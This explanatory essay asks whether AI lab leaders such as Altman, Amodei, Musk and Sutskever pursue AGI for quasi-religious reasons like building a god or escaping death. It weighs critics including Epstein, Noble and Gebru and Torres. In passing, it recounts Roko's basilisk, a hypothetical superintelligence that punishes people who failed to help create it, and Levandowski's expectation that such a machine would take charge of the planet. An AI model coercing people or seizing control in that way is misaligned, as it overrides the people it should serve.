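# Are AI lab leaders driven by quasi-religious aims such as building God or escaping death?

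## What do critics mean when they call the pursuit of AGI a religion?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several rivals are trying to build it. Scholars of religion compared AI research with religion long before most of these companies existed, and since chatbots became popular the comparison has turned into a common criticism. Some critics mean only that talk about AGI sounds like scripture. Others mean that lab leaders, the people who founded or run these companies, want to make a god or escape death. Lab leaders mostly describe their own goals as scientific, medical and economic.

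All sides of the debate use a few common terms. Companies define AGI differently. OpenAI's charter, which Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The singularity is a predicted moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome limits of body and mind, including ageing and death. Eschatology is the theological term for teaching about the end of history and the final fate of humanity.

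When critics call the pursuit of AGI a religion, they may mean that ideas about AGI resemble religious ideas (likeness), that those ideas came from religion (descent), or that religious aims move the people in charge (motive). These claims are easy to confuse, but likeness and descent don't establish motive. For example, a shop that closes on Sundays looks like it is observing the Christian sabbath, and the custom does come from the sabbath, but the owner may just want to watch football. To find out, you'd have to ask whether the shop would still close if the owner had no faith, or if closing began to cost a lot of money.

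### Likeness

Greg Epstein is a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT who serves atheists and agnostics. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he draws on his book *Tech Agnostic* (2024) to argue that the technology industry keeps reusing the patterns of traditional religion. His plainest example is Way of the Future, a church that the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the US tax authorities for the worship of a godhead based on AI. Levandowski closed it in 2021, gave its remaining funds of about $172,000 to a civil rights fund, and announced a revival in 2023.

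Epstein also retells Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from the internet forum LessWrong. In it, a future superintelligence wants to help humanity. The sooner it exists, the more it can help, so it has a reason to punish anyone who heard about it and did nothing to hurry it along. This amounts to a hell for people who decline to build the god. The forum's founder, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned discussion of it. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, told Epstein that he considers the resurrection of the dead and the singularity the same thing.

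Epstein's explanation is that people fear death and how little they control, that religions grew up partly to manage this fear, and that an industry of young atheists has the same fear and turns to the same stories. That seems plausible, but fear of death motivates nearly everybody, so it can't explain why a few people build AGI when most do something else. Also, none of the three men in these examples leads a lab. Levandowski made his money in self-driving cars, Roko posted on a forum, and Cannon sells health supplements.

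Whether any of this counts as religion or only resembles it depends on the definition of religion. The anthropologist Edward Tylor, in *Primitive Culture* (1871), defined religion, at minimum, as belief in spiritual beings. The sociologist Émile Durkheim, in *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912), focused on how religion binds people into one moral community through shared beliefs and practices about sacred things.

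The pursuit of AGI mostly fails Tylor's test for religion. A superintelligence would be a machine in a data center and obey the laws of physics. Even Levandowski said he did not mean a god who makes lightning or causes hurricanes. Cannon does meet the test, but that is because he is a Mormon.

Some circles around AI do fairly well on Durkheim's test. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Ozy Brennan, a writer who belongs to the Bay Area community that grew up around LessWrong, describes going to parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. People in such a group share an account of how the world might end and a view of what a good person should therefore do for a living. But Durkheim's test is easy to pass. Nationalism passes it, and perhaps some football clubs do too. Epstein told Religion News Service that these ideas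 already form a more influential religion than most of the world's religions. He can only mean religion in Durkheim's sense, which leaves open whether anyone involved believes in a god.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, is more concerned with who loses by the belief than with what believers feel. His example in *The Myth of AI* (2014) is machine translation. A translation program draws on an enormous number of human translations and constantly needs new ones because language changes. If the company presents the program as a mind that knows French, nobody thinks of paying the translators. Lanier compares this to organized religions in which people's sacrifices for a deity in practice supported its priests. In *There Is No A.I.* (2023), he extends the point to chatbots and proposes that companies trace each output to the people whose work contributed most to it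 and pay them. His argument would hold even if every executive were privately a sceptic, and if anything it suggests a commercial reason for talking about AI as a being.

In *"Blessed by the Algorithm"* (2020), the anthropologist Beth Singler collected social media posts whose writers used that phrase when a platform had shown their work to a large audience or some automated system had brought them luck. Many were surely joking, but Singler argues that people readily use the language of grace, even as a joke, when they face a system that is powerful, opaque and occasionally benefits them. She takes this as evidence against the old idea that technology drives religion out. The posts are good evidence that AI attracts religious language, but they come from people affected by the algorithms and don't show the aims of those who build such systems.

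### Descent

Two groups can have similar ideas by accident, or because they separately arrived at similar answers to the same fear. Historians who argue that one group's ideas came from the other's must also show how the ideas passed between them.

David Noble, a historian of technology, begins *The Religion of Technology* (1997) in the ninth century, when Christian thinkers started to treat the practical arts as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam lost in the Fall. He follows this hope through medieval monks and friars, Francis Bacon and the early scientific societies to nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI. Noble argues that engineers who think of themselves as secular are still trying to recover what Adam lost.

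Batsheva Labowe-Stoll, in *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, tells a similar story about computing alone. George Boole, whose algebra underlies digital logic, was intensely religious and regarded his mathematics as a divine call. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, wrote a theological treatise on miracles. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, called a late book *God and Golem, Inc.*

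Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing says he cannot accept any part of the "theological objection" to thinking machines, yet she writes that he did not reject it. He then answers the objection in theological terms to show that it fails even on those terms. His remark about the transmigration of souls, which she also cites, is a joke at the expense of people who find thinking machines too dreadful to contemplate. Boole's algebra does not depend on religious belief, and devout mathematicians were common in Victorian Britain.

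Meghan O'Gieblyn traces a shorter history, and a firmer one than the link between Adam and the microchip, because we can name the people who passed the idea along. In *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021), she describes studying at a Bible school in Chicago, losing her faith, and later coming across a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In it she found beliefs she had lost along with Christianity, such as that history was heading somewhere and that the body need not die. She then looked into where these ideas came from. In the early nineteenth century, an English translator of Dante used a form of the word "transhuman" for the change a person undergoes on the way to heaven. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest, later predicted that technology would join humanity into a single planetary mind. Teilhard was a friend of Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism"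 in 1957.

The philosopher Émile Torres has a similar biography. Torres left an evangelical upbringing, took up transhumanism, and later said that it filled "a religion-shaped hole". So transhumanism replaced religion for at least two people, but both had left a strict faith and both later became critics.

For *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared popular books by roboticists and futurists, including Hans Moravec and Kurzweil, with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found the same elements in both: a world divided between good and bad, a sense of not being at home in it, a new world on its way, and new bodies fit to live there. He also argued that promises of salvation help win prestige and funding for the field. This makes it hard to infer motives from public statements, since a researcher who promises an end to death may believe it, may be seeking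 funding, or both.

If belief in AGI does descend from religion, what follows? Philosophers debated the same question about the idea of progress decades before anyone asked it about AGI, and Thomas Moynihan applies their debate to AGI in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. In 1949 Karl Löwith claimed that the idea of progress is eschatology in disguise. He argued that the Bible had taught Europeans to see history as moving in a line towards a fulfilment, and that modern thinkers kept this view, dropped God, and presented the result as a product of reason. If Löwith is right, belief in progress can't properly be called secular, and presumably neither can belief in AGI.

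Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea of progress developed largely independently of Christianity, as the apocalypse repeatedly failed to arrive and people noticed that their inventions and discoveries were accumulating. Christianity left behind questions, such as what history is for, and the expectation that every question has an answer. He thought progress was a reasonable idea until people stretched it to answer those questions, and he blamed that on Christianity, which had made promises it did not keep.

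Moynihan prefers Blumenberg's approach, which seems right for AGI because it lets us examine each belief separately. The belief that computers have rapidly become more capable comes from observation, not from the Book of Revelation. But Moynihan sees the Christian expectation of a thousand years of peace in the hope that an aligned AGI (one that shares human values) will settle all disagreement and bring history to a happy close. He also notes that late medieval theologians distinguished the ways God has acted from the far wider range of ways God could act, which is close to the modern distinction between aligned and unaligned superintelligence. Similarly, he links some AGI enthusiasts' proposals to fill the cosmos with life to the earlier belief that God had already done so because a full cosmos is best.

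Moynihan also distinguishes human extinction from a religious apocalypse, which completes the moral order of the universe, whereas extinction would end that order and leave a universe with nobody in it to care. So a person who fears extinction through AI isn't just repeating the Book of Revelation, and Moynihan insists that the danger may be real. An idea's religious origins don't make it false, just as chemistry isn't false because it came out of alchemy.

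### Motive

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres make the best-known attempt to get from the history of ideas to the reasons why companies build AGI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements:

- transhumanism
- Extropianism, an organized transhumanist movement that began around 1990
- singularitarianism, the belief that the singularity is coming and that people should help to bring it about
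- cosmism, which looks forward to minds merging with technology and spreading through the universe
- rationalism, the community around LessWrong, which tries to improve human reasoning
- effective altruism, which uses evidence to work out how to do the most good
- longtermism, which makes the far future a leading moral priority

Torres presented the idea to a general audience in 2023 in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, calling transhumanism a new, secular religion, meaning a belief system that fills the role of a religion without a supernatural god. Gebru and Torres published the academic paper in 2024. According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they read what leading figures had written and drew on journalists' investigations of projects and money, as well as histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

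Gebru and Torres begin by tracing all seven movements back through transhumanism to eugenics. Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. This ancestry differs from the one Noble describes, and it need not be religious, since people can want to breed or build better humans for secular reasons. Gebru and Torres base the comparison to religion on an eschatology they say the movements share today, in which AGI brings either paradise or doom.

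The same people also appear in one movement after another. Torres's most telling example is the term AGI itself, which was popularized by Ben Goertzel, the founder of modern cosmism. Goertzel got it from a former employee, Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with playing a critical part in the decision to start the company.

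The third strand is money. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were early investors in DeepMind. Thiel had founded a conference on the singularity with Yudkowsky and Kurzweil, and Tallinn helped found two institutes that study risks to humanity's survival. Backers with ties to effective altruism helped fund Anthropic.

Finally, Gebru and Torres cite founders' own statements. Elon Musk called a book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". Altman has written that a good outcome would let humanity flourish more than anyone can yet fully picture.

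This explains much about how the companies began, since the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI did meet the idea of superintelligence in these circles or through people from them. Torres goes further, telling Justin Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that profit is at most half of the explanation for the AI companies, and that almost nobody would be talking about AGI now without these ideologies. That may have been true in 2010, but it is harder to believe of a company that has since taken billions from investors who expect a return, because such a company has reason to carry on even if its founders lose interest in these ideologies. According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, companies such as OpenAI took up the term AGI in the 2010s as shorthand for a machine to rival human intelligence, and it later became central to their marketing. Geraci's complication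 applies here too, with far more money involved.

What drives a field can also differ from what drives a particular person in it. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI don't hold these views, but maintain that the ideologies drive the race anyway. If so, one could accept their whole thesis and still not know what any particular lab leader wants.

Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the acronym groups Yudkowsky, who thinks that AI built with present knowledge would wipe out humanity, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delaying AI causes deaths. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions that would startle an outsider, such as that the future will soon get very strange and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. In the same way, Republicans and Democrats would look much alike to a medieval peasant,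 since both think people should choose their rulers by voting. But two people can share the premises they need to argue with each other without sharing a creed. Many effective altruists worry about AI and have no wish to become posthuman, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven movements the acronym covers.

Brennan is also unimpressed by the religious label. Atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and Brennan is in favor of religion if a community working for a better world is enough to count as one.

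Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is highly polemical and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. One such strand is the Dartmouth summer workshop that gave AI its name, which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed in 1955. Their proposal was based on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. That idea is very close to AGI, and it came more than thirty years before the Extropians. The neural networks behind today's systems grew largely out of another strand, attempts to model the brain.

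In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym*, Torres challenges Lazar to explain the race to superintelligence without mentioning all seven movements, and says it can't be done. That may be true, but a history of the Moon landings has to mention the German rocket program of the Second World War, and that program doesn't explain why Kennedy wanted to go. Torres answers the charge of lumping people together by saying that the seven communities are distinct but look like a single cluster from a distance, and that their quarrels are a case of the narcissism of small differences. Torres partly concedes the point about tone, since Gebru and Torres did mean "TESCREAL" as a criticism of people they consider dangerous.

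In this reply Torres also narrows the definition. Writing for Truthdig in 2023, Torres had counted anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies as a TESCREAList, including Altman and Musk. Now a person must also believe that humanity ought to create one or more posthuman species. This is a better test because it concerns what people want rather than whom they know, but friendships and funding are weaker evidence for it. Critics have to show that Altman, or Dario Amodei of Anthropic, holds the belief. Torres relies on the general claim that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley, including the heads of the AI companies, is a transhumanist. One reader on LessWrong guessed that 5 to 10 percent of adults there are, and neither cites a survey.

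## Do AI leaders hope to escape death?

Someone can be a transhumanist and still expect to die. Critics often merge five different aims:

- curing diseases, as medicine already tries to do
- slowing ageing, so that people stay healthy for longer before they die
- living indefinitely, with no age at which the body has to fail
- mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer
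- bringing back the dead, by reviving preserved bodies or rebuilding people from the records they left

Nearly everyone wants diseases cured, so that wish isn't evidence of a religious motive. Fewer people aim to slow ageing, but they would still die if it worked. Living indefinitely, uploading one's mind to a computer and resurrection are much closer to what religions promise. Anyone who hopes to survive by uploading must also believe that the program would be them, because if it were only a good copy, they would still die. A person can predict any of these things without wanting it for himself.

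### What transhumanists say about death

The Extropians took all five aims seriously. Many signed up for cryonics, the storage of dead people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. The philosopher Max More, who co-founded the Extropians' magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988, later ran Alcor, a cryonics organization in Arizona. The Extropians' mailing list also brought together younger people who later became important in AI, including Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom.

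Bostrom made the best-known transhumanist case against ageing in "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005). A dragon eats thousands of people every day, and nobody can fight it, so the kingdom learns to cope. Officials run trains to deliver the victims, moralists explain that a short life is a blessing, and spiritual men promise another life without the dragon. These excuses delay the work even after engineers see how to build a missile that could kill it. Once the dragon is dead, the king regrets not starting sooner, which would have saved millions of people.

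The dragon in Bostrom's fable stands for ageing, and he thinks people defend ageing because for so long they could do nothing about it. He asks for more years of health, so the fable is closer to a case for slowing ageing than for uploading minds. Religion competes with engineering in the story, offering people comfort while the engineers build a missile to kill the dragon. The fable makes the problem look easier than it is, because ageing is many things going wrong inside the body rather than a single external enemy.

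Several links from this circle to the AI companies are well documented, but they don't show that the founders also picked up a wish to live forever. Cade Metz describes in *Genius Makers* (2021) how DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg went to the 2010 Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky had helped to start, to meet Peter Thiel. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that a book by Ray Kurzweil had persuaded him, around 2001, that human-level AI was a few decades away. Musk and Altman both recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). These links carried money and the idea that machines could overtake people. Legg took a forecast about computing power and data from Kurzweil, and *Superintelligence* is mostly about how AI could go wrong.

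People who hope to escape death tend to be open about it. For *To Be a Machine* (2017), the Irish writer Mark O'Connell visited the cryonics facility Alcor, where staff called the bodies in the tanks patients and charged $200,000 to store a whole body or $80,000 for a head. Aubrey de Grey, who researches ageing, told him that ageing was a catastrophe that kills around 100,000 people a day. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on uploading, traced his interest to his teens, when it bothered him how little one brain could get done in a lifetime. O'Connell also travelled on a presidential campaign bus, built to look like a coffin, with a young man who ran the Eternal Life Fan Club. He saw much of this as an expression of the old Gnostic belief that the body is a prison for the spirit.

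None of these people runs an AI company, but they show what a serious wish to escape death looks like. They spend money on it, let it shape their careers, and talk about it whenever anyone asks.

Kurzweil is the clearest example of someone in AI who hopes to escape death. He expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to arrive in 2045. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that around 2030 the most diligent people will reach "longevity escape velocity", the point where medicine adds at least a year to your remaining life for every year you live. He takes dozens of pills a day to help him live until then, and has signed up with Alcor, a cryonics organization, to be preserved if he dies.

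Kurzweil also wants to recreate his father, Fredric, a conductor and pianist who died of heart disease in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. He kept boxes of his father's papers and hopes that AI can use them, along with other people's memories, to do this. He has already had a chatbot built that answers questions in Fredric's own written words, as his daughter Amy Kurzweil recounts in *Artificial* (2023). So Kurzweil wants all five things, but he is an engineer and author who has worked at Google since 2012, and he does not run its AI lab or any other.

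### Sam Altman

Among current lab leaders, Altman has come closest to wanting his own mind uploaded. In Tad Friend's 2016 profile for the *New Yorker*, he said that merging with AI was our best scenario, described uploading our brains to the cloud as the "full-on-crazy version" of it, and added, "I'd love that."

A year later, in his essay *The Merge*, Altman gave a reason for merging that has little to do with death. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and machines should become one team. Otherwise, humans may be a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. Altman says a merge could mean electrodes in the brain, or that we all become very close friends with a chatbot, which wouldn't require anyone to give up their body. The essay therefore doesn't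 support the reading in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, which presents the merge as a plan to turn people into software and calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist". The *New Yorker* remark is better evidence for that reading.

The startup Nectome planned to connect terminally ill customers to life support, anesthetize them, and pump embalming chemicals into them while they were still alive. Its founders described the process as "100% fatal". Later generations would map the preserved brain and run it as a simulation, so the plan combined uploading with bringing back the dead. Fortune (2018) counted Altman among Nectome's 25 "paying customers" and quoted him as saying, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud."

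The service was not for sale, and Altman and the other 24 had each only put down a refundable $10,000 deposit to join a waiting list, according to MIT Technology Review, which broke the story. Altman was also president of Y Combinator, the startup incubator that had backed Nectome, so his deposit was good publicity for one of its companies. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that Nectome had no idea how to get anyone back out of a preserved brain, and suggested that by then the cloud might be called heaven. Within weeks, MIT had ended its contract with the company (Korosec, 2018, *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*). The deposit shows that Altman took uploading seriously, but a refundable $10,000 was a small commitment for someone with his wealth.

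Altman committed $180 million to Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing. He invested in 2021, Retro announced the $180 million in April 2022 without naming its source, and in March 2023 it emerged that all of it was his (Prakash, 2023). He also put $375 million into the fusion company Helion in 2021, and said the two investments took all his liquid wealth. Fortune (2025) reported in January that Retro was raising $1 billion more, some of it again from Altman. In May 2026 Retro announced the initial close of its next round, at a valuation of $1.8 billion before the new money (Retro Biosciences, 2026).

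Retro's stated goal is to add ten years to healthy human lifespan. Its first human trial began in December 2025, according to Contrary Research. Longevity.Technology's *Retro Bio commences first-in-human trial* describes an ordinary early safety study in Adelaide, in which healthy volunteers receive either a placebo or a drug meant to treat Alzheimer's by helping brain cells clear harmful proteins. Altman is more excited about partial reprogramming, which tries to make cells somewhat younger without turning them all the way back into stem cells.

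Altman has since said repeatedly that he doesn't want to live forever. In 2023 he told Business Insider that the idea was a "caricature". In October 2025 he told Mathias Döpfner, the head of the publisher Axel Springer, that "forever seems like a long time" and that progress needs death and new people, as Windows Central's *Forever seems like a long time* reports. He gave his fullest answers to the journalist Kara Swisher in CNN's *OpenAI's Sam Altman trusts AI will treat most diseases by 2035* (2026). He told her that Retro might only keep people healthy for longer, without extending their lives. He is very sceptical of uploading his brain because someone might mistreat him in a simulation forever. He would like to die quickly and painlessly in his sleep when he is very old. He doesn't seem to want to live on in people's memories either, since he told Fortune (2026) that you get "zero value"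 from being remembered once you are dead.

Altman may have changed his mind about uploading since 2016, or he may have learned that it sounds bad. Retro doesn't settle which, because ten more healthy years is a sensible medical goal and also what someone hoping to last until longevity escape velocity would pay for first. When Swisher asked whether Altman's interest came from wanting to live longer, from science fiction or from something else, he said "kind of all of the above", and then talked about healthcare, because most diseases are diseases of old age. His answer sounds candid. Wanting a long and healthy life for yourself is selfish at worst, and most people want one, whether or not they are religious.

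### Dario Amodei

Amodei's interest in disease began before he worked on AI. According to a 2025 profile in Big Technology, he was a graduate student in theoretical physics at Princeton when his father, Riccardo, died in 2006 after a long fight with a rare illness. Amodei switched to biology. Within four years, a new treatment took the illness from 50 percent fatal to 95 percent curable. Later, while studying proteins around tumors at Stanford, he concluded that biology was too complex for any realistic number of human researchers to understand, and he started to see AI as a way to make up the shortfall.

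This story is convenient for him, because he tells it partly to answer people who call him a doomer and say he wants to slow AI down. But he changed fields years before anyone called him that, and a former girlfriend who knew him in the early 2010s also says his father's death set the direction of his life.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He expects this to eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's and nearly all natural infectious disease, and cure most mental illness. He also suggests that lifespans could double to 150. After that, medicine might extend lives faster than people age, so that most people alive today could live as long as they want, though he adds that biology may not allow it. So Amodei wants to cure diseases and slow ageing, and he regards living indefinitely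 as a welcome possibility. He thinks mind uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but probably won't come within the decade or so he is writing about, and he does not include bringing back the dead among his predictions.

The forecast about lifespan is the weakest of these. Amodei calls it "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. As he admits, that happened mostly because fewer children died. It did much less to extend how long old people live. Alex Zhavoronkov, who has spent years on ageing and whose company Insilico uses AI to develop drugs, says it is "absolute nonsense" to think that AI has brought doubled lifespans close. He told Negrin Ochoa (2026), in *Insilico’s Co-CEO Has Big Hopes That Its AI-Discovered Fibrosis Drug Can Reverse*, that no drug has ever been proven to extend human life. But a forecast can be much too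 hopeful without being religious.

Amodei himself objects to the religious framing. He dislikes hearing leaders of AI companies talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thinks it is dangerous to see practical technological goals "in essentially religious terms". He ends the same essay by calling the world he has described "a thing of transcendent beauty".

A world without disease, poverty or tyranny does look like a secular paradise, and the investor Albert Wenger goes further on his blog, Continuations, finding in Amodei's essay a deep longing to submit to gods. Some of his evidence is thin. The essay's title comes from a poem, and when Wenger asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude whom it associates with "loving grace", it answered Jesus Christ. That answer reflects how the phrase is used in English rather than what Amodei believes. Wenger's better point concerns the Culture,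 the society in Iain M. Banks's novels that Amodei holds up as an example, where kindly machine minds run everything. Amodei uses the novels to argue that fairness and cooperation win in the end, and doesn't ask for machine rulers. Still, when he considers how people will make a living once AI does all the work, one possibility he mentions is that AI systems run the economy and distribute resources to humans.

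The counterargument is that people want cures for ordinary reasons. Much of Amodei's essay explains why intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". Cells grow at their own speed, trials take time, and some data doesn't exist yet, limits that would not apply to a god. Amodei also has a personal reason to want cures. He and Kurzweil both lost their fathers to illness in their early twenties. Kurzweil hopes to have his father back, while Amodei wants other people's fathers to get treatment in time. The king in Bostrom's fable also regrets that help came too late, and that regret can make a person hurry as much as religious belief can.

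### Elon Musk

Musk, who founded xAI (now part of SpaceX), may be a counterexample. He also spoke to Döpfner in 2022 and told him that we shouldn't try to make people live for a very long time. Most people never change their minds, he said, so if they didn't die, society would be stuck with old ideas. He said he was not afraid of dying and thought it would come as a relief.

He has softened a little. At Davos in January 2026 he called ageing a very solvable problem and said people would probably find ways to extend life and perhaps reverse ageing. But he said he had not put much time into it, and he still saw some benefit in death because a society of very old people might ossify. In 2020 he said that implants from his company Neuralink might one day let people back up their memories and download them into a new body or a robot. That is close to uploading, although he was describing what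 the technology might do, not what he wanted for himself.

If Musk means what he says about his own death, he is spending billions on building superintelligence without hoping it will save him from death. Altman now makes much the same argument for dying, so it is harder to treat the wish to live forever as a motive that lab leaders share.

### Billionaires with bunkers

The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thinks the very rich want to escape more than death. *Survival of the Richest* (2022) opens with five wealthy men who paid him to come to a desert resort, where they asked whether Alaska or New Zealand would be safer after a collapse and how they could keep their guards loyal once money was worthless. He calls their outlook "the Mindset", the belief that with enough money and technology, the winners can escape the damage they help to cause and leave everyone else behind. He sees bunkers,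 colonies on Mars, anti-ageing research and mind uploading as versions of this escape, and he names Altman and Kurzweil among those who hope to upload themselves.

The five men came from technology investing and hedge funds. Most of the big names in anti-ageing research are also investors, or founders of companies not known for advanced AI. Marcus lists Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who co-founded the anti-ageing company NewLimit with money from Thiel's venture fund, and Jeff Bezos, who reportedly helped fund Altos Labs. Larry Page is a less clear case. According to National Geographic, he was running Google when it started Calico, its ageing-research company, in 2013. Google bought DeepMind a few months later.

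Altman fits Rushkoff's description best of the lab leaders. He told Friend in 2016 that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land in Big Sur he could fly to. His longevity funding fits less well with the idea of leaving everyone else behind, because he expects treatment to be widely available. He told Swisher that a treatment for ageing would have an enormous market, since everybody gets old, and that competition would make it cheap, though that may be wishful. Amodei also hopes for treatments that reach the public.

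Building AGI would be an odd way to try to escape death, since Altman, Amodei and Musk have all warned that it could be catastrophic for everyone, and a bunker would offer little protection from a superintelligence. It makes sense only for someone who expects to die anyway. Bostrom defends something like this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), comparing the development of superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A lab leader who accepted the comparison would have a selfish reason to hurry that grew stronger as he aged. Altman doesn't talk like such a person. He told Swisher that when he turned 40, he thought of it as traditionally about the halfway point and felt okay about that.

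## Do AI leaders think they are building a god, or do other motives explain their work?

A person can expect to die and still want to build a god, but hardly any AI company leaders have admitted to wanting this. People in the industry talk about gods and demons mostly to scare the public, attract investors or tease their rivals.

### Who talks about gods

Anthony Levandowski, who founded an AI church called Way of the Future, is the main exception. In 2017 he asked a Wired reporter what else you would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, other than a god. He expected such a machine to take charge of the planet, and he wanted it to know who had helped it and to treat people as its beloved elders. That sounds like an attempt to win favor with a future ruler, though many people have worshipped gods for the same reason. The church had no building and held no regular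 services. When he revived it in 2023, he told Bloomberg that a couple of thousand people wanted a spiritual connection with AI.

Musk used religious language as a warning. In October 2014, while arguing for regulation, he told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and compared the people building it to the man in the story who is sure his pentagram and holy water will keep the demon under control. Musk was understood to be speaking figuratively, and other people's talk of gods should not be assumed to be literal either.

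Musk says he then fell out with Google's co-founder Larry Page over whether machines should replace us. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports Musk's sworn testimony that in 2015 Page predicted an AI utopia and called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over digital life. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of this insult. He was suing OpenAI at the time and owned a competitor, and the claim that he founded OpenAI out of concern for humanity helped his case.

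Page's own version is hard to find. But the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Page and Musk argue at a party, gave a similar account in *Life 3.0* (2017), well before the lawsuit. Tegmark recalls Page saying that digital life was the natural next step in the evolution of the cosmos, and that things would almost certainly go well if people let digital minds go free. Tegmark was friendly with Musk, who had donated to his institute. If Tegmark remembers correctly, Page comes closer than any current lab leader to meeting Torres's test, the belief that humanity ought to create a posthuman species. But Page seems to have thought of these minds as our descendants, and he could be very proud of them without worshipping them.

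Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, told his shareholders in June 2024 that he was born to bring about superintelligence. He expected it within about ten years and thought it would be 10,000 times smarter than people. Son was explaining what he planned to do with the shareholders' money, though he made it sound like a religious calling. A year later he told them he wanted SoftBank to become the biggest platform for superintelligence. He may well believe all of it, since SoftBank has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI, but he is an investor and doesn't run a lab.

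Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, mocked this kind of talk in a YouTube interview the same month. He said it was a turnoff when people in technology talked about building "one true AI", as if they thought they were "creating God". He was promoting Meta's alternative, in which businesses and individuals would each make their own AIs, so it suited him to make his rivals sound like a cult. In 2025 he set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and promised everyone a personal superintelligence, so he may have objected only to the idea of a single AI.

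### Ilya Sutskever and the bunker

The best evidence of religious feeling inside a lab comes from journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with about 90 current and former OpenAI employees. Much of that evidence concerns Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. His beliefs still matter because he now runs his own lab, Safe Superintelligence.

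According to people who were present, Sutskever told his researchers in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," and assured them that going into it would be optional (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025, *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*). One researcher who was there told Hao that a group including Sutskever believed AGI would bring about a rapture: "Literally a rapture." Some evangelical Christians believe that in the rapture God will take believers up to heaven.

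Sutskever gave a practical reason for the bunker. He thought AGI would be so powerful that governments everywhere would want it, and that the people who built it would need protection. Manhattan Project scientists worked behind fences and guards for similar reasons. People who expect God to take them to heaven also have no need for a bunker. The researcher was describing what other people believed, which is weaker evidence than hearing it from them. Still, the researcher had heard Sutskever talk about AGI at work and insisted on the word.

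Hao and Charlie Warzel had already reported two other scenes in The Atlantic in 2023. At a retreat for OpenAI's leaders, Sutskever set fire to a wooden effigy that he had commissioned to represent an AI that does not do what people want. This account came from two people familiar with the event, who may or may not have been there. At the company's 2022 holiday party, Sutskever led employees in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" Hao and Warzel name no witness to the chant, but many employees would have heard it. Three people who worked with him said he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader.

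These scenes fit Durkheim's test well because chants and fires help bind a group together, but chants aren't unique to religion, since sales conferences have them too. The effigy stood for the AI that Sutskever was afraid of building, so if this was a religious ceremony, the AI had the role of the devil in it.

His private writing from a few years earlier is much drier. In a July 2017 email to Musk and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, which OpenAI later published, he argued that slow computers might explain every past failure to build AGI. He asked to expand the company's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, priced the equipment at up to $12 million, and guessed that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. He expected that within three years AI would solve robotics, prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming contests, and that there would be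 convincing chatbots. These were testable predictions, though robotics is still unsolved and the rest came late.

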